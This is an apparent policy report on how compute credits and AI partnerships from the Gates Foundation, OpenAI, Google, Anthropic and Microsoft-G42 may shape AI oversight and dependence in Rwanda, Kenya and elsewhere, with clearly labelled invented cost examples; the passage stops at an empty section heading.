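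The foundation's wider budget suggests that oversight is not its priority. In September 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. According to Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*, 40% will go to education, 40% to health care, 10% to agriculture and 10% to digital foundations such as language data. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) describes the foundation as focused less on safeguards than on spreading the technology's benefits. That is a defensible choice for a charity that exists to reduce disease and poverty, but it means governments will find much more money for AI tools in clinics than for AI regulators.

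### The foundation's work with OpenAI and Google

The Gates Foundation had already made a smaller agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced that the two would together commit $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to primary health care in Africa, beginning in Rwanda. They aim to reach 1,000 clinics and the surrounding communities by 2028. AI tools would help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork.

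OpenAI and the Gates Foundation jointly committed $50 million, according to OpenAI's page and Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. Pollard writes that OpenAI committed the money "alongside the foundation", which could be read as meaning that OpenAI is paying the whole sum. OpenAI does not say how the commitment is split between the partners or between cash and technology.

The programme has a clearer target than Anthropic's, with a first country, a number of clinics and a date. If it reaches all 1,000 clinics, the average will be $50,000 each, including technology at the value the partners assign to it. But OpenAI doesn't promise any public datasets or benchmarks in its announcement, so the Anthropic partnership may produce more resources for people who use other models.

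Recent aid cuts also limit how freely a government can choose. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, notes that the OpenAI programme launched about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. Observer adds that 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries cut their aid to poorer ones last year. A health minister who dislikes the terms of an AI partnership now has fewer other donors to approach than a few years ago.

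Google is the foundation's partner in agriculture. Their joint $100 million programme aims to reach 200 million smallholder farmers in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and gives money and computing resources to local organisations such as Wadhwani AI in India. By working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the foundation avoids depending on any one of them, but its recipients may still depend on a single company. A clinic that gets its tools from OpenAI, for example, gains little from a farming charity's use of Google.

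Observer argues that these deals give a handful of companies early influence over which tools, datasets and standards become widely used. This is plausible, although the article doesn't identify a standard that any company has changed. Such influence could appear in the foundation's new language-data coalition. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), the foundation is convening 59 partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. They plan to publish openly licensed data, but haven't settled how to govern the coalition. Whether speakers of the languages can outvote the companies may matter more than how much each company contributes.

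### A grant and compute compared on eight points

A cash grant and a gift of compute may have the same face value, but they leave the recipient in different positions.

| Point | Cash grant | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What it can buy | Anything the grant agreement allows, including staff | Time on particular machines or models |
| Cost to the giver | Its face value | Usually unknown, and possibly far below list price |
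| Withdrawal after delivery | Difficult once the money has arrived | Easy for credits, difficult for hardware |
| What the giver can see | Reports, accounts and visits | Records of use, and sometimes the content |
| What the terms forbid | Uses outside the grant agreement | Uses outside the agreement or the provider's terms of service |
| Exit cost over time | Usually falls as the recipient spends the money | Usually rises as the recipient builds on the system |
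| Export controls | Little direct exposure | Direct exposure for chips, possible exposure for remote access |
| Giver's own stake in regulation | Usually indirect for a foundation or aid agency | Direct when an AI developer or cloud company gives |

Much oversight work needs very little compute. Eticas's main test of the Brazilian hospital software used fewer than 3,000 patient records, which an ordinary laptop could handle. Auditors of a welfare system mostly need access to documents, legal help and people to interview the affected families, and compute credits can't pay for any of these. A university with plenty of credits and no money will therefore probably test models rather than audit welfare offices, even if the provider has no preference between the two.

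The cost to Anthropic is harder to establish. The company already offers non-profits and educational institutions a discount on Claude, and in October 2026 it announced a 40% discount for American government partners. Running the model may cost the company even less than these discounted prices, particularly if the machines would otherwise stand idle. If demand exceeds capacity, however, donated use displaces sales, and the gift costs about what customers would have paid. Unused credits cost almost nothing, so a pledge of credits can be much larger than the support recipients eventually get.

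A foundation can cancel future grant payments, and some agreements let it reclaim money that the recipient has misused. But it can't remotely stop a researcher who has already been paid. A provider, by contrast, can suspend an account in the middle of a project. Developers also retire old models, so a hospital may have to repeat its safety checks on the replacement even if it is on good terms with the provider.

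Providers also learn more than grant-makers do. Requests to a hosted model pass through the provider's systems, so the company can generally see how much a customer uses and when. Whether it can read or keep the content depends on the contract. This may hardly matter for a farming charity, but a regulator testing a company's model through an account with that company might reveal its test questions to the company before publishing the results. The regulator would need a contract that prevents this.

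Terms of service can obstruct safety research more directly. They commonly forbid using a model to write malware or to find ways around its safeguards. A safety researcher may need to attempt both, and would then need the company's permission. Some developers also bar customers from using a model's output to build a competing model, which could affect a university that wants to train a Hausa-language model. Grants have restrictions too. American private foundations, for example, generally can't earmark money for lobbying, so a civil-society group may need other funding to campaign for an AI law.

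Neither party can change export controls. The American government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries, and it could extend those restrictions to remote use. Export controls also affect a recipient of cash that wants to buy the same chips, but that recipient can spend the money on something else.

The giver's own stake in regulation matters most for a ministry or regulator. Anthropic makes the product that the recipient may have to restrict, while the Gates Foundation doesn't train AI models for sale. The foundation isn't a complete outsider, though, because Gates still has financial ties to the technology industry. According to Pollard, he has acknowledged a "potential bias" but insists that profit doesn't motivate his views.

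### What is known about cloud credits and lock-in

The best evidence on compute credits is about start-ups. Kim and Widder (2025), in *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, used the investment database Crunchbase to study Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which together control two thirds of the cloud market. All three run accelerators, programmes that give young companies money, contacts and compute credits. Accelerators accounted for 79.5% of Google's investments outside the United States, compared with 26.8% of those inside it. Kim and Widder interpret this as a way of establishing influence in newer markets.

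Kim and Widder describe several ways cloud companies tie start-ups to their services. Some Google accelerators require participants to use Google's cloud and take an "AI-first" approach. Egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, make leaving more expensive. Contracts with a minimum spend commit customers to future purchases, much as Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya's government to commit in advance to buying computing. Amazon offers AI start-ups $300,000 in credits, three times what it offers others. Kim and Widder think this steers founders towards businesses that use a lot of compute.

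This is good evidence of what the cloud companies offer, but weaker evidence of lock-in. Crunchbase records investments, not attempts to switch providers, and the study can't show how many start-ups would have chosen the same cloud without the credits. Its results also don't fully apply to governments. Google may own a stake in a start-up, which it can't do with a health ministry. But a ministry might find it harder to switch for other reasons, since it may need a new tender, a new privacy assessment and retraining for thousands of nurses.

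Governments do seem to worry about this. Janet Zhou, a director at the Gates Foundation, told Reuters that the Anthropic partnership's focus on public goods came partly from governments' fears of "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty". This is second-hand evidence of what governments think, since it comes from a funder. It also suggests that recipients influenced the programme's design. Better evidence would come from tracking public bodies after their credits run out and recording which stay with their provider, which switch and what each choice costs.

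### Which kinds of compute leave the giver in control

A giver generally keeps the most control over usage credits and the least over machines that a public body owns.

1. Usage credits leave the developer in charge of the model, the terms, the price after the credits run out and the recipient's access. The recipient can take its prompts and results elsewhere, but not the model.
2. General cloud credits let the recipient choose its software, including open models, which anyone can download and run. The provider can still suspend the account, and the recipient may pay to move its data.
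3. Donated hardware keeps working if the donor loses interest. The donor may still control spare parts, software licences and maintenance, and a loan of machines gives it more power than a gift.
4. Publicly owned machines have no donor who can switch them off. Their owner still depends on chip suppliers, electricity and engineers, and perhaps on a foreign lender.

Contract details can change this order. A recipient may have more freedom with cloud credits that carry no minimum spend and require a year's notice before suspension than with a donated server that only the donor's staff can repair. A university may also prefer usage credits because the machines it could afford to own wouldn't run the models it wants to study.

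Owning computers doesn't make a government more likely to use them for oversight either. Brazil's national AI plan is worth about $4.25 billion up to 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than 0.5 per cent of it is for AI oversight and governance. Several governments are trying to build public computing capacity, but they will still need to fund their auditors.

### An invented example of the cost of refusing

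Suppose a supporter asks a university laboratory to leave its model out of a comparative safety test. Agreeing would cost the laboratory *c* dollars, in damage to its reputation and less useful results. The laboratory thinks there is a probability *p* that refusal would end the support, and losing the support would cost it *E* dollars, the exit cost. The expected cost of refusal is therefore *p* times *E*, and on purely financial grounds the laboratory will agree if

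*c* < *p* × *E*.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the laboratory has $250,000 left in a cash grant. *E* is then $250,000, so the laboratory would agree to any request that costs it less than $50,000. Now suppose it has $250,000 in credits instead. If it lost them, it would also spend $120,000 moving its work to another provider and lose $80,000 through delay. *E* rises to $450,000 and the threshold to $90,000. If leaving the model out would cost the laboratory $70,000, it would refuse the request from a donor of cash but agree to it from a donor of credits.

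| Invented case | Cost of replacing the support | Other losses | Exit cost (*E*) | Threshold when *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Usage credits | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 | $90,000 |
| Grant that pays irreplaceable staff | $250,000 | $300,000 | $550,000 | $110,000 |
| Credits with interchangeable models | $150,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 | $34,000 |
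| Cash grant near its end | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Credits near their end | $50,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 |

The grant would instead give its donor more influence than the credits give theirs if it paid salaries that the laboratory can't fund another way. If the grant ended, the laboratory's Hausa-speaking evaluators would find other jobs, and losing a trained team might cost $300,000 on top of the lost grant money. This is a realistic worry because small research groups often depend on a few people with short contracts.

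The result also reverses if the work can run on several models and a replacement is cheap. Reducing the costs of migration and delay to $20,000 lowers the threshold for credits to $54,000, still slightly above the grant's. If another provider or an open model can also do the work for $150,000, the threshold drops to $34,000. A laboratory that wants to stay independent should therefore keep its work portable and know what a substitute would cost.

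In this example, leaving the provider becomes more expensive over time for the recipient of credits. Near the end of the support, the recipient of cash has little left to lose. The recipient of credits has only $50,000 of credits left, but it has built more on the provider's system, so moving would now cost $150,000 and the delay would cost another $100,000.

The result is just as sensitive to *p*. If the laboratory thought that a provider of credits was only 11% likely to cut it off, the threshold in the basic case would fall to about $50,000, level with the grant. A large company might well be reluctant to punish a small university, since doing so would look bad in the press. But a company has a more direct interest than a foundation in a test of the company's own model, so it is more likely to make the request.

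The same calculation can lead to self-censorship if the laboratory's director overestimates *p* and drops the test without asking the provider. A written promise to continue support whatever the laboratory publishes would lower *p*, and an honest supporter would lose nothing by making it.

The formula leaves out professional duty. Some regulators would refuse such a request no matter how much support was at stake, and some researchers would consider it misconduct to agree. The formula also leaves out what the support achieves. A laboratory that complies with such a request on one test but uses its credits to find dangerous faults in ten other models may still do more good than one with no support.

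### The case for credits

Comparing $250,000 of credits with $250,000 of cash slightly undervalues the credits, because a company may never have offered that much cash. If credits cost their provider much less than their list price, the provider can afford to give away more of them. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told Pollard that the foundation's $1 billion was a "tiny proportion" of what technology giants spend on commercial products. The foundation also argues in its annual report that affordable access will need action from those companies as well as money from governments and philanthropy.

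Some work requires the provider's own product. A Kenyan laboratory that wants to know whether Claude gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili has to use Claude. A foundation could give the laboratory cash to buy access like any other customer, which would keep the company out of the funding decision. That is probably better when the laboratory is testing the company that would otherwise give the credits, but it would use grant money that could have paid for another researcher.

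Public goods reduce the danger further. If Anthropic and the Gates Foundation publish the crop data, language data and benchmarks they have promised, people can use them with any model after the credits run out. Suzman writes in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that AI's data, infrastructure and markets are concentrated in a handful of wealthy countries. Open datasets are a practical way to change at least part of that. The benefit is less certain for connectors, which give Claude direct access to other software. They will be easy to reuse if Anthropic builds them on open standards, but if it doesn't, a health ministry that has linked its records to Claude would have to pay for new links when it changed models.

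Competition also helps, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want to be useful in the same regions, and a company that hopes to win a customer from a rival may pay for the switch. Rwanda will have OpenAI's tools in its clinics and has a separate agreement with Anthropic that includes credits for its developers, so it should be able to compare terms. Governments can also use open models if they can pay for machines and engineers.

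These alternatives help a government least when few models work well in its language. A ministry working in English can probably switch between several models, but one working in a language that only one model handles well has one realistic supplier, however many companies offer it credits. Open data in African languages could therefore do more than another round of credits to preserve a ministry's ability to switch suppliers. Competition also does little to increase scrutiny of the industry as a whole, because rival developers can compete for a ministry's business while all preferring light regulation.

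## Anthropic's agreement with the government of Rwanda

In February 2026, Rwanda and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum of understanding that covers health, education and the work of government software developers. Anthropic had never made an agreement this broad with an African government. Rwanda had no binding law on AI at the time, and the ministry that helped design the programmes also makes AI policy.

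### What the two sides announced

Anthropic promises support in health, government software development and education. It will help the health ministry with its plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work on malaria and maternal deaths. Government developers will get Claude and Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, along with training and credits for the API, which lets other programs send requests to Claude. In education, the memorandum incorporates an agreement from late 2025.

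The health part of the agreement is the vaguest, since Anthropic names no tool, clinic or budget. ICTworks reports that Rwanda is exploring a national health intelligence platform with the company, but neither Anthropic nor the government mentioned one when they announced the memorandum.

*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, covers the same areas as Anthropic's announcement but leaves out the credits and the number of licences. Anthropic quotes the minister, Paula Ingabire, as wanting AI to "enhance governance", while the ministry quotes her as wanting it to "enhance public service delivery". The difference is probably harmless, but it suggests that neither announcement is a reliable guide to the wording of the agreement.

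The education programme is better documented. Anthropic (2025) announced it in November 2025 with ALX, a company that trains young Africans for technology jobs and has more than 200,000 students. ALX's students use Chidi, a study assistant that runs on Claude and responds with guiding questions rather than answers. In Rwanda, up to 2,000 teachers and a group of civil servants were to take an ALX course on using AI at work. Those who finish get a year's access to Claude, which apparently accounts for the memorandum's 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators.

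*ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of Education, also lists what each party contributes. Anthropic covers the cost of running the model, and ALX provides the training and delivery. The government contributes policy guidance, institutional support and access to schools, but no money.

### What is non-binding and what is unpublished

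A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do without obliging them to do it. The trade news site CoinGeek and *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* (Sofi, 2026) both describe Anthropic's memorandum with Rwanda as non-binding. That is very likely right, although neither party addressed this in its announcement, and these memorandums sometimes contain a few binding clauses, for example on confidentiality.

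Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* reported that Anthropic and the Rwandan government hadn't shared the details of their agreement. Their announcements don't give the value of the Claude credits, the number of developers who will receive them, or the price of Claude once they run out. They also don't say where Anthropic will process Rwandan data, whether it may keep any, how much notice it must give before retiring a model, or how either side can end the agreement.

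A non-binding agreement lets either Rwanda or Anthropic leave without a penalty. The two are in similar positions now, but Rwanda would have more to lose if a ministry built an important service on Claude, because the ministry would lose that service if the agreement ended, while Anthropic would lose one customer.

### From training to dependence

The agreement could affect oversight even if Anthropic never asks for a favour. Public employees would learn Anthropic's tools and build services on them, which would make the tools expensive to replace. The officials who should regulate the company would then have a reason to avoid upsetting it, though only part of this sequence has happened.

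| Step | In place by November 2026 | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Public employees learn Claude | The education programme has run for a year | Government developers come to prefer Claude |
| Services depend on Claude | ALX's students use Chidi | Health and other public services depend on Claude |
| Replacement becomes costly | Few local specialists can adapt language models | Rwanda stays with Claude because leaving costs too much |
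| The regulator relies on the company | One ministry works with Anthropic and makes AI policy | Officials go easier on Anthropic as a result |

Chidi, part of the education programme, was released in November 2025, and Anthropic counted more than 1,100 conversations with it within two weeks. The three partners reported their first results a year later (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). Government developers matter more for dependence than teachers or students do, because they decide how public services work.

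Anthropic is one of several organisations teaching Rwandans about AI. A programme run with MIT RAISE, a university initiative on AI education, and its partner Day of AI had reached more than 5,000 teachers by the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Education's *In Rwanda, First Round of National Day of AI Training*. That is more than twice as many teachers as Anthropic's full plan covers. The programme aims to teach them to question AI as well as use it. The ICT ministry also had Cenfri, a non-profit think tank, run a session for the government's chief digital officers that included governance, according to iAfrica's *Rwanda Trains Government's Chief Digital Officers in AI*.

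How developers use Claude will partly determine whether services come to depend on it. If a developer writes an online tax form with Claude Code, the form will keep working after the licence ends, though the tax office may have trouble maintaining code that nobody there wrote. If the form sends each taxpayer's question to Claude, the question feature will stop working when access ends. Chidi depends on Claude in this second way, and API credits pay for more services like it. Sofi writes that the health ministry is already designing its workflows around Anthropic's model, but gives no example.

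The difficulty and expense of switching to another model are also mostly a matter of prediction, but there is some evidence about the availability of people to do the work. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to natural-sounding Kinyarwanda, the national language. He could think of two people, and both were busy for the rest of the year. This is one employer's experience, but if it's typical, a ministry that wanted to move a Kinyarwanda service to another model might wait a long time for help. The same shortage explains why the government would accept training from almost anyone who offers it.

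Rwanda can also turn to OpenAI, another large AI developer. RADIOTV10's *Key things to know about Rwanda’s newly established National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026) reports that the OpenAI and Gates Foundation programme launched an app for health workers in February 2026, the same month as the memorandum. The app listens to a consultation and helps the doctor or nurse choose a treatment. It can't replace Chidi, but it gives the government experience with a second supplier.

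The end of the teachers' free year of Claude will be the first practical test of dependence. Someone will then have to pay for it, or the teachers will have to use another tool or go without. If most of them switch easily, the critics will have overestimated the problem, at least in education.

### One ministry to promote AI and oversee it

Anthropic says it worked closely with the ICT ministry to design its programmes. The ministry also housed the government's AI Office until June 2026, when the Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to take over the office's responsibilities, according to iAfrica. The ministry is responsible for setting up the new agency.

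Ingabire described the agency to The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, as "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation". According to the article, *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, the agency's mandate covers research, training, ethics and safety, industrial growth, commercialisation and bringing AI into government. KT Press, a Rwandan news site, reports that the agency will also coordinate regulation.

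One body would therefore help ministries adopt AI, attract the companies that sell it, and oversee its safety. If a health tool that uses Claude started giving nurses bad advice, the agency might have to criticise a project it had promoted and a supplier it wanted to keep. Anthropic didn't create this conflict of interest, which would also arise with OpenAI or a Rwandan company, but the memorandum makes it more immediate. There is also a practical argument for combining the roles in a country with few specialists, since the people who install a system are often the first to notice when it fails.

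The agency's first appointments suggest a focus on AI adoption. allAfrica's *National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* reports that President Paul Kagame named chiefs of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships in October 2026. None of those titles mentions safety, although others may be in charge of it. The chief operations officer, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which helps bring AI tools into health, education and agriculture. The hub has about 25 billion Rwandan francs from the Gates Foundation and other partners, according to allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). Running the hub was good preparation for managing AI projects, and it also means that one of the agency's leaders comes from a programme that outside funders pay for.

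Rwanda's data-protection law and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution provide some checks from outside the agency. The centre works on the governance of new technologies and will continue alongside the agency.

The agency's lack of power may be a bigger problem than a conflict of interest. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, points out in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that the agency can bring people together and guide strategy, but may not be able to force anyone to comply. Without legal powers, even an independent agency couldn't make Anthropic change a product.

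### Sofi's complaint about outside review

Sofi, writing a month after the signing, objects that no parliamentary committee, international body or civil-society group had to review the deal, because no rule anywhere requires this for a commercial AI partnership. Sofi doesn't accuse Rwanda of carelessness; the two parties could follow normal practice and still give nobody else a say. Sofi also asks who could renegotiate if Anthropic retired a model, raised its prices or changed how it handles data.

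Sofi compares this with medicine, where ethics boards protect patients when drug companies run clinical trials with health ministries. The comparison fits particular tools better than the memorandum as a whole. An ethics board reviews studies with a written plan and known risks, and it could review a Claude-based tool for cervical-cancer screening in the same way, but it would find little to review in a promise to support the health ministry. Review would be most useful after a ministry has chosen a tool and before patients depend on it, which is close to what Sofi recommends.

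Sofi also draws a comparison with Huawei, which built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Some governments now find switching too expensive and too politically difficult. The analogy probably overstates the danger, because a government can change AI models without taking down masts. It would still need to rewrite prompts, repeat safety checks and retrain staff, but this takes less money and work than replacing a network, and good software design can reduce both.

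Sofi also claims that the agreement has no provisions for disclosing what would happen to Rwanda's medical-surveillance priorities if Anthropic's commercial strategy changed. This may be true, but readers can't verify it while the text is private. The lack of a published text is good evidence for Sofi's main point.

To fix this, Sofi wants the African Union to apply its existing AI frameworks to private partnerships. Companies that work inside government health or education systems would have to disclose their arrangements, and standard terms would cover prices and the retirement of models.

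American teachers have shown that Anthropic will accept enforceable terms. In November 2026 the company agreed to contract language on safety and privacy for school districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to Education Week's *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026). Apart from some research and safety uses, Anthropic can't train its models on data from students, teachers or other customers. It must also warn customers about data breaches, even after a contract ends. The terms cover only one product, and districts have to opt in when they sign future licences.

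The teachers' case also suggests that support from AI companies doesn't always silence the recipient. The American Federation of Teachers has a $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to run a training academy, and the standards came out of work for that academy. But the union, with nearly 1.9 million members, has more bargaining power than Rwanda's ministries, and it was negotiating in Anthropic's home market. Rwandan teachers can't check whether the unpublished documents give them similar protection.

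### Who pays for adoption, and who benefits

Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Devex that the announcement "is about adoption, really, rather than building local capacity". He also thinks others bear Anthropic's cost of winning users, and he told Rest of World that many people would end up "forced to use that technology".

Alayande is right that Anthropic gains from other people's work in the education programme. A company entering a new market normally has to find customers and teach them to use its product. In Rwanda, ALX does the teaching and the government provides access to schools, so Anthropic reaches thousands of possible customers without building a sales force. But Anthropic also carries a real share of the cost, since it pays to run the model and the government spends no cash. The worry about compulsion is more speculative, and would become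 serious if a ministry made Claude the standard tool for its staff.

His point about capacity is stronger, at least on oversight. Programmers who learn Claude Code will probably become more productive, and some of what they learn will be useful with other tools. But neither party mentions teaching officials the skills a regulator needs most: testing Claude, comparing it with rival models and deciding when a service shouldn't use AI.

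### Rwanda's reasons for moving early

Rwandan ministers present the partnership as serving the government's own goals. In the February announcement, Ingabire said the government wanted AI that suited local conditions and that it could use across the whole country. When the Cabinet approved the agency, she argued for it by saying that countries that move early will capture the new industries and well-paid jobs. The same reasoning applies to the memorandum.

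The government also kept some freedom to change its plans. Ingabire said in November 2025 that possible uses of the tools "remain under review", and that training civil servants first would prepare them to use AI responsibly. The education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, promised to judge the pilot on measurable improvements and to expand only what worked. Anthropic says the partnership prioritises "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced". The company could most easily support that claim by publishing the exit terms.

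WeeTracker's *Rwanda Signs Landmark AI Deal With Anthropic, Betting Big On Tech Leapfrog* (2026) calls the deal a bet that AI can speed up development where older approaches have fallen short. Sofi calls it a calculated bet that attracting big technology partners early will help draw further investment. It's a reasonable bet for a small country. Rwanda gets tools and attention now for very little money, and an early partner may get better treatment than later ones. Most of the possible drawbacks come later, when the free access ends and the government has fewer people who know how to work without Claude.

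### What has changed since the signing

No evidence has emerged so far that the agreement changed Rwanda's position on AI oversight. The government's 2023 policy, *The National AI Policy of Rwanda*, devoted roughly 70% of its substantive content to skills, by Mugisha's estimate. Ingabire said at the time that this was deliberate, so that regulators would understand AI before the country wrote binding rules. The policy also promised to strengthen regulators' ability to understand and regulate the technology. In November 2026 Rwanda still had no binding duties specific to AI, as one would have expected from the policy even without the agreement.

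The new agency is the largest institutional change since the signing, but there's no sign that Anthropic asked for it or influenced its mandate. Ingabire's explanation, that AI work was scattered across several institutions, is plausible. Mugisha wants Rwanda to follow the agency with an AI law requiring both developers and the organisations using their systems to keep assessing risks. If the government drafts such a law, the main question will be whether later drafts keep the duties on developers.

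Anthropic already has a direct way to influence Rwanda's education policy. The 2025 programme set up a joint working group of ALX, Anthropic and the government, whose findings from the pilot are supposed to inform the national policy on AI in education. This could well improve the policy, because the group will know what happened in Rwandan classrooms, but ALX and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the pilot's success.

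Once the education policy appears, readers can compare it with the group's findings. A policy that lets schools choose among tools and requires an outside evaluation would suggest that the government kept its independence. A policy that makes Chidi the default would need evidence that students learn more with it. Procurement records and decisions under the data-protection law could provide similar evidence about the health ministry. The patients whose data Claude might handle there have no seat in any working group.

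## Microsoft and G42's stalled data centre in Kenya

In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42 announced a data centre in Kenya, but the project stalled before construction began. The companies wanted the Kenyan state, which would host and regulate the data centre, to be a guaranteed customer as well. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic, by contrast, requires little public money.

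### What the companies and governments agreed in 2024

G42 and Microsoft announced a $1 billion package during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. The largest piece was a data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres from Nairobi. G42 would arrange the money and, with local partners, build a campus powered entirely by geothermal energy. Microsoft would use it to sell Azure, its cloud platform, across East Africa. The service would open within 24 months after definitive agreements were signed. According to Capacity, Microsoft planned about 100 megawatts at first and eventually 1,000.

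The American and Emirati governments helped write the letter of intent that Kenya's ICT ministry was to sign with Microsoft and G42. Semafor's *Africa’s forgotten battleground in the US-China tech war* (2025) describes the project as a way for Washington to loosen China's grip on Africa's digital infrastructure. G42 had cut its ties with the Chinese company Huawei in late 2023, after American officials reportedly objected to them. A financier involved in the Kenyan talks told Semafor that the Emirati government was "scrambling to give the US something" to make up for G42's relationship with Huawei.

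The package also included AI training for all government employees and a language model in Swahili and English. In return, Kenya promised to run public services on the new data centre and adopt a "cloud-first" policy encouraging public bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud. It would also set up a "trusted data zone", where data from other countries could be stored in Kenya but stay under those countries' laws, limiting the reach of Kenya's own law. Kenya made these promises well before the parties had settled how to pay for the project.

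### How the project stalled

When Semafor's reporters visited Olkaria in 2025, the site was untouched. Two people with direct knowledge of the project said that the companies and the government were still looking for a business rationale 15 months after the deal. Nobody had worked out what the cloud services would be for, beyond the government's own use. That August, ministry officials and a Microsoft delegation had discussed data sovereignty and possible partnerships for government services, but neither side's proposals are public.

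The ministry also sent Kenya's National Treasury a concept note to unlock funding for the project. The Treasury didn't approve it, according to officials quoted in Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

The best account of the dispute is Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year. The government couldn't provide guarantees at the level Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down. The companies might scale back the project.

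John Tanui, the ministry's principal secretary, disagreed that the talks had failed. He told Bloomberg that the scale of the data centre "still requires some structuring" and that the parties were still discussing electricity. Investor.bg's *Голям център за данни на Microsoft в Африка се бави*, a Bulgarian version of the Bloomberg report, adds that talks on a 60-megawatt project with a local company, EcoCloud, were continuing.

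The project was still stalled in September 2026, when Microsoft gave responsibility for East Africa to an executive with a background in government relations (Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). A month later the company was reportedly closing the engineering operations of its development centre in Nairobi (Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations*). Developers from that centre were going to mentor East African start-ups under the 2024 package. By the start of December, there was no news of a restart or a formal cancellation.

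### What a purchase commitment does to a budget

A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for a fixed amount of capacity each year, whether or not the buyer uses it. Suppliers want one because they pay for land, buildings and chips before the first customer arrives, and at Olkaria the only obvious customer was the government. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* describes the request as a guarantee that Kenyan public bodies would buy a defined amount of computing. The published accounts don't give the amount, the price or the number of years, so the figures in this example are invented.

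Suppose the state reserves 100 units of computing a year at $500,000 each, or $50 million in total. If its ministries use only 40 units in the first year, the state still pays $50 million. That is $1.25 million for each unit used, with $30 million of the total spent on idle machines.

A ministry then has to choose where to run a health-records service that needs 10 units. It could use a state data centre for $3 million a year, or the company's platform.

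| Invented case: a service that needs 10 units | No purchase commitment | 60 reserved units idle |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly bill on the company's platform | $5 million | $0 |
| Yearly bill in a state data centre | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cheaper choice for the state | State data centre | Company's platform |
| Cost of waiting a year for a privacy audit before moving to the platform | $0 | $3 million |

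Because of the commitment, each year of auditing costs the state $3 million, even if the company is happy to wait. Without it, the ministry would keep the service in the state data centre, and the audit would delay nothing.

The pressure depends on how much the state would save. Kenya already has government data centres at Ruaraka and Konza, and it would have to pay for much of their staff and equipment even if some services moved out. If moving the health records saved only $500,000 a year, delaying the move by a year would cost only that much. The pressure depends even more on how much capacity the state commits to reserve. A state that reserved just the 40 units it already used would have no idle capacity to fill. The pressure is greatest when the supplier bases the commitment on what it needs to finance a large data centre rather than on how much computing the government needs.

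### Customer, host and regulator

A government with such a commitment would have reasons to be lenient with several kinds of rule. Audits are the clearest example, because they delay the use of capacity the state has already bought. If a regulator had to suspend a service over a security fault, the state would also keep paying for the capacity unless the contract excused it.

Data-location rules, which require certain data to stay in the country, would burden a company that served Kenya from abroad but could help one with a data centre at Olkaria, since competitors without a local site couldn't bid for the same work. For a committed customer, a rule that kept sensitive data off commercial clouds altogether would be the costly one. If 20 of the 60 idle units in the invented example were meant for such data, the rule would leave $10 million of computing unused each year.

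The government would have a stake in the electricity sales as well as the computing, because the state controls KenGen, the power company that set aside 342 hectares at Olkaria for an industrial park that would eventually support the data centre. An energy regulator might reasonably want a data centre to use less power during shortages or help pay for new power stations. Either requirement would make the project more expensive, and the company could ask for a larger guarantee to compensate.

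Much of this conflict is within one ministry, as in Rwanda. Kenya's ICT ministry negotiated with Microsoft and G42, asked the Treasury for money and wrote the country's cloud policy. It also courts the industry, and CIO Africa's *Kenya Convenes Cloud And Data Centre Leaders To Accelerate Digital Hub Ambitions* describes a forum at which Tanui gave the keynote to companies including Oracle and Safaricom. According to Whitehead's October article, a minister met Microsoft and discussed, among other subjects, the company's support for Kenya's National AI Policy. Microsoft was thus offering help with AI policy while its largest project in the country remained unsettled. But the data-protection commissioner has a separate office, and the Treasury has already shown that it can block the ICT ministry's plans.

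### Whether Kenya changed any rules

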